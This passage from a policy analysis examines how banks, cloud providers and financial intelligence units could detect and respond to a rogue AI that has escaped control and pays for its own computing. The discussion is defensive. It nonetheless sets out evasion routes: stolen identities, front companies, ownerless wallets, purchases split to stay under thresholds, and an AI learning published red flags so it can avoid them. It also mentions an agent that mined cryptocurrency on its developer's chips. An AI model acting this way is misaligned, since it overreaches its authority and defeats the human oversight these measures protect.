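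In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider the possibility that the customer is an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an AI that applied in its own name, but not one that used a front company, which is a legal entity. It would stop an AI with a stolen identity only if the provider discovered the theft.

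They also suggest that a provider could treat a customer whose source of funding is unclear as high-risk, and cut off its access if it doesn't explain. This comes closer to joining payment and computing records. A customer paying from an ownerless wallet might struggle to explain its funding, though a front company with paying customers would do so easily.

The main obstacle to using this scheme against rogue AI is its high threshold. Egan and Heim wanted to cover developers of the most powerful models, so they suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. They set the threshold high because monitoring every AI project would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They left aside the computing needed to run a finished model, which an escaped AI would need first. An AI renting one server at $22,900 a month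 would take 182 years to spend $50 million.

A customer could also stay under the threshold by splitting its purchases. Egan and Heim expect each provider to look for one customer posing as several, but finding purchases split between providers would require competitors to share information, which US antitrust law may restrict. They asked the government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

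In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule with a much lower threshold. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, American cloud companies and their resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign person who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that the definition of cloud services included free trials, so the rule would have been useful against an AI that relies on them. But the checks were aimed at foreigners, and an AI with a stolen American identity would have looked like a domestic customer.

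The draft seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by a company that sells identity checks, still described the final rule as pending in 2026. According to the post, providers would have a year after publication to comply, so even a rule issued today would not bind them until late 2027.

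US export controls now include customer checks. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made them a condition of some licences to sell chips to China. The buyer must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### What the November 2026 rule asks about customers

From 2009 until November 2026, the US government held that export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, an abbreviation it shares with the Bank for International Settlements), narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

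An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from those places.

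A provider therefore has to know where its customer is based, who owns it and how much computing power it uses. The provider could learn all of this without finding out whether the customer is run by a person or an AI. If an AI rented a server in the name of a Canadian freelancer, the provider would record the freelancer as the customer.

The threshold is also too high to catch an AI early. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie, writing about an earlier rule, equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. By that ratio, the new threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each, which would cost $2.2 million a month to rent at the H100's list price.

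Two features of the rule could still be useful models. The rule applies when a customer's use passes the threshold after the chips were first exported, so a provider cannot rely on a single check at the start. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, and a provider that uses this exemption presumably needs some idea of what its customer's software does. The Bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but a request to cover small customers with no known owner would go well beyond the rule's aim of keeping American chips from foreign adversaries.

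### Multiplying three signals

Suppose a monitor could combine bank and cloud records for the 100 million agent accounts in the earlier example, 100 of which are rogue. It looks for three signals, with invented frequencies:

| Signal | Rogue accounts | Innocent agents' accounts | How many times likelier for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the account's income goes on rented chips | 80% | 4% | 20 |
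| Only software ever logs in to the cloud account | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| The bank account, cloud account and web domain all date from the same week | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |

If the signals are independent, the values in the last column can be multiplied to give 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 999,999 by this number gives about 1 to 10, so roughly one in eleven accounts with all three signals is rogue.

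The monitor would flag 20 rogue accounts and 200 innocent ones. Because it requires all three signals, it would miss the other 80 rogue accounts. Even so, a team could thoroughly investigate the 220 flagged accounts.

The signals are not independent. A genuine AI start-up spends most of its money on chips, lets software run its servers and opens all its accounts in its first week. It shows all three signals just because it is a new AI company. The next table adds such start-ups to the calculation without changing how common each signal is overall.

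| Start-ups with all three signals | Innocent accounts flagged | Rogue accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 20 | 1 in 61 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 20 | 1 in 510 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |

With 10,000 start-ups, the combined evidence is only about 2,000 times more likely if the account belongs to a rogue AI, down from 100,000 times. The single monitor in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 900 and caught 90 rogue accounts. Using three data sources would therefore have roughly doubled the strength of the evidence but caught 70 fewer rogue accounts.

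A team could easily make this mistake by testing the signals one at a time. The 10,000 start-ups are a small fraction of the 500,000 innocent accounts with even the rarest signal, so the team would get all three ratios right and still overestimate the combined ratio fiftyfold. To avoid this, it would have to count how often innocent accounts show all three signals together. If the signals always occurred together, the two weaker ones would add no information, and one alert in 10,000 would be true.

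A fourth signal would add little if start-ups also show it, but one they don't show could be worth more than the other three combined. Suppose investigators contact the person named on each of the 10,220 accounts in the third row. Half of the rogue accounts turn out to use the name of someone who has never heard of the account, and some mix-up makes one in 1,000 innocent accounts look the same. Keeping only the accounts with this signal leaves ten rogue ones and about ten innocent ones.

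### North Korea's remote workers

This kind of mismatch has exposed people who earned honest wages under false names. For years North Korea has had IT workers, many of them based in China and Russia, take remote jobs with Western companies and send the pay home. Many did the work they were hired for, so to the employer's bank the payments looked like a programmer's ordinary wages.

Christina Chapman, of Arizona, helped such workers from October 2020 to October 2023. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities to get jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Employers posted laptops to Chapman's house, where she kept them running so that workers abroad could control them remotely and appear to be logging in from the United States. When federal agents searched the house, they seized more than 90 laptops, with notes on them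 showing which company and identity each belonged to. Chapman had also sent 49 devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

The delivery records were the most revealing, because dozens of employers had sent equipment for different people to one house. But each employer had only its own delivery slip, and the carriers, which had all the addresses, had no reason to compare them with payroll records.

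Individual employers have caught workers through their devices and networks. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a programmer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check on an identity that turned out to be stolen. On 15 July his new laptop began loading malware, and the security team cut it off about 25 minutes after the first alert. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that keystrokes from a remote worker at Amazon took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, instead of the tens of milliseconds expected from a computer in the United States. The delay suggested that someone far away was controlling the laptop.

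Payment records linked the workers to one another. Some wages went by direct deposit into Chapman's own accounts, and she sent money on to people abroad. A bank could have noticed that one customer was receiving several other people's pay. In another case, which the Justice Department announced in June 2025, American helpers set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the workers look like employees of legitimate businesses. Employers' payments went through those accounts, so investigators could trace them to the people behind the companies.

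Detection took anywhere from minutes to years. KnowBe4's alert came quickly because the worker's laptop loaded malware, and he might have gone undetected for much longer if he had only written code. Chapman's operation ran for three years, and the one with the shell companies ran for about three, from 2021 to October 2024.

An AI with dispersed accounts would resemble these workers in earning lawful income under stolen names, but it would leave less physical evidence. It would not need a company laptop, so there may be no parcels to trace or house to search. Its logins might come from a data centre far from the person named on its identity documents. Because lawful AI agents also log in from data centres, contacting that person would be a better check than looking at the login location.

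### Computing power that leaves no purchase

All of this assumes that the AI pays for its computing. If it uses stolen cloud credentials, the victim is billed instead. The ROME agent didn't even need stolen credentials, because it mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips. In such cases, the victim or the cloud company has to notice the extra use.

Home hardware is hard to monitor through payments because buying it leaves one record, and running it leaves very little. Someone who already owns a gaming computer can run a small model on it and pay only for electricity. Small cloud providers are another gap. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a few large companies with the staff to carry it out, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A reseller with a handful of servers may keep poor records or operate in a country where the rules don't apply. These gaps matter most early on, when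 an AI runs as a single copy on modest hardware.

### Who may put the records together

A cloud company can start combining payment and computing data without anyone's permission, because it already has each customer's bills, login history and card or account details. It could look for customers who pay for one server from many accounts and ask them about the source of their funds, though it has no data on their income.

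A bank has the income records but would struggle to get the rest. Section 314(b) protects only sharing between financial institutions. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 allows a cloud company to give a bank or other private party customer records that don't include the content of the customer's files, but contracts, state privacy laws and European data-protection law may still forbid it. The bank also could not reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) had prompted the request.

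The same Act generally bars cloud companies from volunteering those customer records to the government, except in cases such as a life-threatening emergency. Investigators can demand the records with a subpoena, which can cover the customer's name, session times, network addresses and the card or bank account used to pay. They can then search FinCEN's database for that name or account. This is the most complete way to lawfully combine payment and computing records in the United States today, but investigators must already have a specific customer in mind.

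To search for unknown customers, the government would need routine reports from cloud companies. They are not among the businesses that file SARs, and Congress would probably have to add them. The Treasury, which oversees FinCEN, is at least familiar with both subjects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The government could start modestly by asking cloud companies to report customers found to be using stolen identities, along with the accounts that paid. Genuine start-ups would seldom appear in those reports, and FinCEN could compare the payment accounts with the SARs it already has.

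## How long official red-flag lists take to catch up

Banks look mainly for patterns that somebody has already described to them. Many of these descriptions are typologies, which financial intelligence units (FIUs) usually publish with a list of red flags. The record for other crimes suggests that banks could wait years for a typology of rogue AI.

### From the first victims to a bank's software

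FinCEN's work on cryptocurrency investment scams shows how a typology comes about. In these scams, which the perpetrators call "pig butchering", a stranger befriends someone online and gradually persuades them to put their savings into a fake trading platform.

In *Statement by Dara Daniels*, Daniels (2024), a senior FinCEN analyst, told Congress that law enforcement agencies and other partners had all seen the scams increase. FinCEN worked with them for some time before it issued an alert on 8 September 2023. The alert (FinCEN, 2023) combined their information with published reports and the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that banks had already filed. It described the scam stage by stage and listed 15 red flags, such as a customer with no history of using cryptocurrency suddenly sending a large sum to an exchange or taking out a second mortgage to buy coins.

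Each bank then had to decide how to use the list. Software can look for a home loan followed by a transfer to an exchange. But five of the 15 flags depend on something the customer mentions, such as an investment tip from a new online contact, so they are more useful to branch staff than to a monitoring system. There seem to be no published figures on how long banks take to change their rules after an alert.

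FinCEN gave banks a key term to put in their reports. Banks and other firms referred to the alert in 437 reports in December 2023 and in more than 1,560 in August 2024, according to Daniels. The increase may be partly due to more scams and partly due to firms being slow to start using the alert.

FinCEN studies these reports and uses what it learns in later publications. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 33,904 reports, covering about $12.7 billion in suspected scam activity, and issued a new alert with more red flags the same day. The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* explains that a financial institution typically sees only one phase of a scam. An FIU can put the phases together only after enough firms have reported what they saw.

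### Four crimes compared

The table measures the delays for four crimes in the United States.

| Crime | First documented cases | First FinCEN alert | First figures from SARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | October 2013 | September 2016, 35 months later | July 2019, 34 months after the alert |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | September 2021 | September 2023, 24 months later | September 2024, 12 months after the alert; full analysis after 36 months |
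| Deepfake identity fraud | 2023 | November 2024, 10 to 22 months later | None by June 2026, more than 18 months after the alert |
| Cheque fraud using stolen mail | No clear start | February 2023 | September 2024, 18 months after the alert |

The starting dates are the least certain. For business email compromise, the table uses the month from which the FBI counted losses (CU Times, 2019), but the first frauds were probably earlier. FinCEN's *Advisory to Financial Institutions on E-Mail Compromise Fraud Schemes* (2016) cites about 22,000 reported cases since 2013, so the crime was well established before banks received official red flags. The SAR figures come from a 2019 analysis in which FinCEN found that monthly reports had risen from nearly 500 in 2016 to more than 1,100 in 2018.

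For investment scams, the starting date is the date of the earliest FBI notice about them that FinCEN's 2023 alert cites. The FBI presumably heard from victims before it wrote the notice, so the true delay was longer than 24 months. The first SAR count is the one Daniels gave Congress. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026) dates the full analysis to 3 September 2026, eight months after the last report it covers. Outside researchers working from public sources were quicker. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) appeared in December, two months after its data collection ended, though it accounted for only $521 million in losses.

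A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording made with AI. FinCEN (2024) wrote in its alert on deepfakes that reports of their suspected use in fraud had begun to rise in 2023, but gave neither a month nor a total. As of June 2026, FinCEN's list of studies, *Financial Trend Analyses*, still included none on deepfakes.

People have stolen cheques from the post for a long time, so measuring the delay from the first case would mean little. FinCEN issued its alert on these thefts in response to a nationwide surge. Its analysis covered only February to August 2023 and appeared a year after that period ended. For human smuggling, another old crime, FinCEN issued an alert in January 2023 and published its analysis of the reports 43 months later, in August 2026, according to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity*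 (2026).

If banks had to wait 24 to 35 months for red flags on rogue AI, an AI renting one server at $22,900 a month could spend $550,000 to $800,000 in the meantime. The wait would start only when somebody documented a case.

FinCEN can move much faster when an event is already public. In July 2020, hackers took over famous people's Twitter accounts to ask for bitcoin, and FinCEN issued an alert the next day. FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* lists a warning about possible evasion of sanctions on Russia dated 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In May 2026, FinCEN published a notice on human trafficking at the football World Cup a month before the tournament began.

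FinCEN therefore doesn't always wait for cases. But in these examples it was warning about familiar crimes in new circumstances, and banks already had some idea what to look for. If an AI company announced that a model had escaped, FinCEN could probably send out a known wallet address within a day. It would need much longer to describe the signs of an AI that had been saving money quietly.

Criminals' methods can also change while a list is in use. Fraudsters posed as a chief executive or other senior manager in 33% of the email compromise cases that FinCEN sampled from 2017, but in 12% of those from 2018. False invoices became the most common method. The 2016 advisory covered both methods, so banks still had relevant red flags, but FinCEN did not update it until July 2019.

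### What FIUs have published about AI agents

FATF's main publication on the subject is a "horizon scan", a survey of possible future risks. Officials discussed AI at a FATF meeting in June 2025, the scan is dated 2025, and the Isle of Man's gambling regulator passed it on to firms on 29 January 2026, according to Isle of Man GSC's *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (2026).

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* defines AI agents as autonomous systems that can make decisions and act without human intervention, but in its scenarios the agents always work for a criminal. In one, a professional money launderer builds agents that shop, gamble and move small sums between accounts. In another, agents recruit people to lend their bank accounts, and the agents then manage the payments.

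FATF treats general AI, meaning AI with broad, human-like reasoning, as a separate, "still-theoretical" category and worries about what criminals could do with it. An ordinary agent that lacks such reasoning could still end up without a principal if its owner abandoned it, but FATF's scenarios leave out that possibility.

FATF takes a similar view in its July 2026 update on cryptocurrency. It warns that attackers can use agents to find weaknesses in smart contracts and write code to exploit them, and that criminals who run open models on their own hardware can avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services. FATF wants cryptocurrency firms to have controls they can update quickly as new typologies appear, but the update includes no typology for an agent acting on its own behalf.

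As of June 2026, FinCEN's public list of alerts, advisories and notices also contained nothing on AI agents. Its September 2026 alert was about scam centres. FATF cites an alert on AI from Luxembourg's FIU, but that alert is about the use of deepfakes and AI to get around banks' checks. Another country's FIU may have covered AI agents, and FinCEN also issues non-public advisories, so banks may know more than outsiders do.

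The closest substitute is FinCEN's deepfake alert, whose warning signs include coordinated activity among similar accounts, rapid transactions by a new account, and logins from a place that doesn't fit the customer. These might help a bank find an AI's dispersed accounts. They would do little to expose a front company with genuine documents or an agent that oversteps its authority on its owner's account, and an ownerless wallet has no identity documents to check.

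The alert also shows that banks detect some deepfakes late. According to FinCEN, they often found them by rechecking the documents from when the customer joined, in some cases only because the account had already shown other suspicious activity. A rogue AI's account might never show activity that prompts a recheck.

### Who should see the red flags

Banks need to see a red-flag list to use it, but publishing the list means an AI might read it too. FATF warns that criminals could train AI on typology reports and official guidance so that it recognises red flags and avoids them. A rogue AI might not have to search for the list, because developers train models on large amounts of public text, which could include FinCEN's website.

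Some red flags remain useful even though human criminals can read the alerts too. A scammer can't take a victim's savings unless the victim moves them. Similarly, an AI might find it easier to change when it makes payments than to do without computing power. An FIU could publish the signs that follow from an AI's needs and withhold those that depend on its habits. But lawful AI start-ups have the same needs, so the signs that are safest to publish may also cause many false alarms.

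The main advantage of a public alert is its reach. About 1,300 financial institutions filed the reports behind FinCEN's 2026 scam analysis. A public list would also reach firms outside banking, such as a small company that rents out servers, and people who might otherwise lend an AI their name. Lawful users of AI agents could see what banks were looking for and object if the signs were unfair.

A confidential alert reveals less than a public one but reaches fewer firms. FinCEN already has a suitable forum, FinCEN Exchange, which it set up in 2017 for government agencies and private firms to share information. FinCEN says a 2019 Exchange meeting on email compromise included banks, money transmitters and technology companies. Singapore privately tells banks the thresholds that apply on its information-sharing platform. But the more firms an FIU includes, the more likely the list is to leak.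 Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the indicators worked.

FIUs could share such indicators abroad through existing secure networks, two of which FATF names: the Egmont Secure Web and FIU.net. Sharing them would matter if an AI opened accounts in several countries, since a confidential American alert would not help a bank in Luxembourg.

An FIU could also send indicators directly to banks' monitoring systems, much as antivirus companies send out updates. Banks would not have to turn written alerts into rules themselves, which could save weeks or months. The FIU could withdraw a bad indicator just as quickly. But American banks must be able to explain their filters, so they could not simply install a secret rule. An error would also affect every bank at once.

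An FIU could combine these approaches by publishing a general description of the problem, discussing less obvious signs with a group of banks and cloud companies, and sending specific wallet addresses straight to monitoring systems. Known addresses are best suited to being sent directly because they cause few false alarms and quickly become less useful once the money moves.

### Writing indicators before there is a case

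People have foreseen a financial threat years before banks received red flags for it. In July 2020, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a paper, since cited by FATF, with scenarios for the use of deepfakes against the financial system. FinCEN's alert came 52 months later. Banks could not have learned from the scenarios alone which signs would work in practice, but FinCEN could have taken them as a reason to start testing some.

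The easiest early step would be for FinCEN to ask banks to add a key term whenever they file a SAR for some other reason and also suspect that an AI with no principal controls the account. FinCEN could do this without any red flags, and it could then count and read reports that would otherwise be scattered among many types of fraud. Banks still could not report an account for AI control alone, so the count would leave out most lawful earning by such AIs.

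Experiments with test agents could provide the first actual indicators. FATF already lists testing agents' behaviour on synthetic data as a possible way to improve detection, but trials with real payments would be more informative. Researchers would compare the test agents' accounts with those of lawful agents and keep only the signs that were clearly more common among the test agents. A trial of six months or a year would be shorter than the delay in listing red flags for email compromise or investment scams, and it could finish before the first real case.

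Such a list could do harm if the test agents were unlike a real rogue AI. Banks might report many lawful agents, and those reports might then appear to confirm the list. Suppose 1,000 banks each reported a bakery because its new purchasing agent paid suppliers at night. An analyst would find night-time payments in every report and might conclude that they were a good indicator of rogue AI. Complaints from victims can correct this kind of mistake with investment scams, but there might be no such complaints here.

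The FIU could check a provisional list by following up a random sample of the resulting reports to find out whether a person could still stop the agent. If someone could in nearly all cases, the FIU should drop the indicators that led to those reports. It could also have the list expire, perhaps a year after publication, unless it repeats the trial with newer models.

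## Acting on an alert without shutting out lawful users

If banks closed every account flagged in the example of 100 million agent accounts, they would cut off 90 rogue AIs and about 100,000 lawful customers. Banks can take milder steps instead, most of which they can reverse if the customer turns out to be innocent.

| Response | Who decides | Speed | Reversible? | Cost to an innocent customer |
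|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof of a principal | Bank, card firm or exchange | Minutes to days | Yes | Time and some privacy |
| Lower the spending limits | The same firms | Immediate | Yes | Refused purchases |
| Delay payments | The same firms | Immediate | Yes, but not a missed deadline | Late fees, annoyed suppliers |
| Keep the account open and watch it | Investigators ask, the bank decides | As long as the paperwork takes | Yes | Privacy |
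| Freeze the money | Bank, stablecoin issuer, court or sanctions authority | Immediate for a firm, slower through a court | Usually | Unpaid rent and wages |
| Close the account | Bank | Days to weeks | Seldom | Finding another bank |

The bank would start by asking the account holder to confirm that the agent is hers and to pause it for a few minutes. An honest baker could do this over the phone. Email would be less safe because the agent may be reading her inbox. Video calls and face recognition are also less reliable than they once were, because deepfakes can impersonate people and manipulate biometric authentication, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *FATF Publications* (2026). These checks would not catch a front company, because its director would pass them without faking anything.

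A bank can apply limits and delays only to the payments that concern it. If it held only first payments to new payees for a day, the baker's regular suppliers would still get their money on time, and she could cancel a payment she hadn't authorised. A one-day delay would barely hinder an AI that rents computing power, but a $1,000 cap would, since that pays for about eleven days of an H100 chip at $2,860 a month. The same cap would block the baker's $1,500 flour bill unless the bank exempted suppliers she already used.

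Freezing an account is harder to justify. A bank can block one under its contract with the customer, but a government generally needs a court order or a sanctions listing, and an AI's lawful income may not provide grounds for either.

### Watching an account or closing it

Closing an account protects the bank but can end an investigation. In the example of ten accounts that pay for one server, closing one would cost the AI $2,290 a month, which the other nine could make up by paying about $254 more each. Investigators would lose the transfers that might have led them to those nine.

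American investigators can ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open. Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions* explains that a customer who has to move is likely to go to an offshore institution that investigators cannot monitor. FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) advises banks to get the request in writing from a supervisor or a government attorney. The request should state its purpose and last no more than six months, though investigators can renew it. The bank may refuse. If it agrees, it must keep filing suspicious activity reports (SARs).

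Since 2021, section 5333 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* has protected banks from liability under the Bank Secrecy Act for keeping an account open as an agency requested. The protection does not cover anything the bank did before the request or does after the request's end date. A federal agency must notify FinCEN before making the request, and a state or local agency needs FinCEN's agreement. The agency must also send FinCEN a copy of the request within two business days, so FinCEN could notice if two agencies were watching accounts that belonged to the same AI.

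Watching a rogue AI also carries risks. Over six months, the AI with ten accounts could rent $137,000 worth of computing power, and investigators might not know what the computing power was for. Investigators could shorten the wait by tracing the accounts first, then asking the banks and the hosting company to act on the same day.

The ban on telling customers about SARs, which Britain and the EU also have, helps to stop suspects from moving their money. But an innocent customer may not learn why her payments are late, and so cannot correct the mistake. An unexplained new limit may also give a suspect nearly as strong a hint as a letter about the SAR would. One way around this is to make the pause test routine. If a bank asked every customer with an agent to take it twice a year, plus a few at random, a request would reveal nothing about a SAR.

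Banks sometimes close accounts without being told to. FinCEN, as quoted by JD Supra, says that no number of SARs obliges a bank to end a customer relationship. But according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, repeated SARs often created an expectation that the bank would do so. The article adds that this may have led banks to close the accounts of restaurants, convenience stores and hair stylists because these businesses handled a lot of cash.

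Lawyers and bankers disagree about whether FinCEN's October 2025 guidance, which relaxed repeat filing, will help such customers. Fewer repeat SARs should mean less pressure to close accounts. But *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion column in American Banker, argues that banks used to file SARs instead of dealing with the risk, and will now have to restrict or drop the customer. It predicts that ordinary retail customers will suffer first because they bring in little profit. The column offers no figures to support its forecast, but its point about profit fits the history of other risky customers.

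### Stablecoins that an issuer can freeze

The issuers of the two best-known stablecoins, USDC and Tether, can freeze the coins in a chosen wallet, even a self-hosted one. Some issuers can also destroy ("burn") coins at the authorities' request. No company can cancel bitcoin, because it has no issuer. Freezing or burning coins is the only response in the table that would directly affect an ownerless wallet with no account at an exchange.

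An issuer's power to freeze wallets is also easy to misuse. The holder of a frozen wallet may have no customer relationship with the issuer and not know whom to ask. A human owner could at least come forward and explain where the coins came from. If nobody did so within a month, that would be some evidence that the wallet had no human owner, although people who value their privacy might also stay silent.

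Marino and Juels suggest requiring human approval for unusual transfers, which would be milder than a freeze, but they acknowledge that an AI could trick people into approving whatever it wanted. They also suggest wallets that need more than one signature, where the extra signatures might come from other, trusted AI agents. A principal who held one of the keys could stop a payment without anyone's help, but somebody has to set up such a wallet before the agent gets the money.

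Freezing may also drive users away. FATF describes a financial conglomerate in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to it, the conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. FATF attributes the launch directly to the freeze, and wants governments to make sure issuers are technically able to carry out lawful freezes. Such a coin would be useful to a rogue AI only if a hosting company accepted it or someone would exchange it.

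### The record of de-risking

Banks have often responded to financial-crime rules by closing or refusing whole classes of accounts instead of assessing each customer, a practice known as de-risking. The US Treasury published a strategy against it in April 2023. According to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, the strategy concentrated on three groups: small and medium-sized money-transfer firms and similar businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones.

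These customers do carry some risk. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) notes that terrorist groups or people under sanctions have used all three. But migrants depend on the money-transfer firms to send wages home, and a senior official at the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) said that de-risking also blocks humanitarian aid and disaster relief. *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023), from the small-bank trade group ICBA, reports the strategy's finding that the practice drives financial activity out of the regulated system, making it harder for investigators to see.

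The Treasury concluded that the main cause was profit, according to its press release, reprinted by Compliance Alliance. Compliance costs can use up what a bank earns from a small customer. Banks also told the Treasury that they avoid types of customers that might get them into trouble with regulators or the police, Thomson Reuters reported.

The same calculation could lead banks to refuse AI agents. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from the baker's account and an alert costs $150 to review. Two alerts in a year would cost more than the account earns, and one a month would cost $1,800. But if only 0.1% of lawful agent accounts triggered an alert each year, reviews would cost an average of 15 cents per account, and the bank would have little reason to refuse agents as a class. A bank could prevent many repeat alerts by recording that it had already checked the baker's night-time orders.

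Reliable totals of account closures are hard to find, even for the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents from nine of them. It could not say how often they had turned customers away over politics or religion, or what this had cost the customers (Brown, 2026, *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*).

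### Fair-banking rules since 2025

The OCC's review followed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that President Trump signed on 7 August 2025. Under the order, banks must base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It also told regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, in ways that could lead banks to close accounts for political reasons.

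Regulators have since done much of this. In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced a rule that bars them from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk (OCC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed its own version in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026). In June, the agencies removed more references to reputation risk from their joint documents (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026).

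The OCC published its full findings in October 2026. It found, for example, that Capital One had declined to serve both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organisation. Brown reports that the OCC accepts money-laundering rules as a valid reason to refuse a customer, but warns that banks could use them as a "pretext". Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the report.

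These measures would give users of AI agents only limited protection. The order's definition of unlawful debanking covers lawful business activities that a bank disfavours "for political reasons". A bank that refused all agents because their alerts cost too much would probably not be covered, even if it had assessed no one individually. The order also gives customers no right to sue. The April rule restricts regulators, not banks, but it would stop the two agencies from pressing a bank to drop a company run by AI merely because a scandal might follow.

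### Who would lose if agents counted as high-risk

Small firms would be hurt first. A large company can afford staff to answer a bank's questions, but a baker who bought an agent because she had no time for paperwork would struggle to answer them herself.

Some disabled people would lose more than other customers if banks blocked AI agents. A man who cannot use his hands might pay his bills by telling an agent what to do. Without it, he might have to give a carer his password, which would expose him to theft and make it harder for the bank to know who was making the payments. Any proof of control that required typing or a branch visit could also exclude him.

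Developers who test their own agents may have the accounts that look most like a rogue AI's, because they use home-made software and spend heavily on computing power. Many could switch to self-hosted wallets within a day.

Other users might stop telling their banks about their agents and let the agents pay with saved card numbers. A few might turn to firms abroad. FATF reports that some offshore cryptocurrency firms attract customers with weaker identity checks and lower prices. It also found that countries which prohibit cryptocurrency services have made no progress in punishing firms that operate there illegally. An unenforced ban on agent accounts might leave regulators with less information than before.

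### Strict limits or a graduated rule

Supporters of strict limits can fairly object to the comparison with de-risking, because a migrant whose money-transfer firm loses its bank may have no other way to send money home, while most people who lose an AI agent can still make payments themselves. Limits are also easy to relax later, as Denton points out in arguing for restrictions on agents, whereas a rogue AI that had copied itself to several providers might be impossible to recall.

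Opponents can reply that strict limits would fall almost entirely on lawful users and do little about front companies. Paying manually is also not an option for someone who cannot use his hands. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many rogue agents strict limits would stop and how many lawful users would leave, and nobody has measured either.

A graduated rule might work as follows. After an alert, the bank asks the principal to confirm and pause the agent, and leaves existing payments alone. If she doesn't answer within three working days, or the agent keeps paying during the pause, the bank caps and delays payments to new payees. If nobody has shown control after two weeks, it freezes the agent's access but lets a verified person keep using the account. It closes the account only if the identity is false or no entitled person exists, and only after asking investigators. Every restriction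 expires after a month unless a staff member renews it and records why.

The next table applies the rule to the accounts flagged in the earlier example. The assumptions are that 95% of the lawful customers and half of the rogue accounts pass the first check, and that 90% of the remaining lawful customers and five more rogue accounts pass within two weeks.

| Stage | Rogue accounts | Lawful accounts | Share that are rogue |
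|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Capped after the first check | 45 | 5,000 | 1 in 110 |
| Frozen after two weeks | 40 | 500 | 1 in 14 |

On these assumptions, the bank would freeze 500 lawful accounts instead of 100,000, but 50 of the 90 rogue accounts would pass. Some of those 50 would belong to agents that had overstepped, and their owners would now know to check them. Most of the others would probably belong to front companies.

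Banks could test the graduated rule against strict limits by randomly assigning flagged accounts to one or the other for three months. The trial would use only caps and delays, and would include test agents whose designers had agreed to take part. Banks would count how many test agents each rule stopped, how much those agents spent before being stopped, and how many lawful customers left. About 2,000 lawful accounts in each group would be enough to tell a 4% departure rate from a 2% rate.

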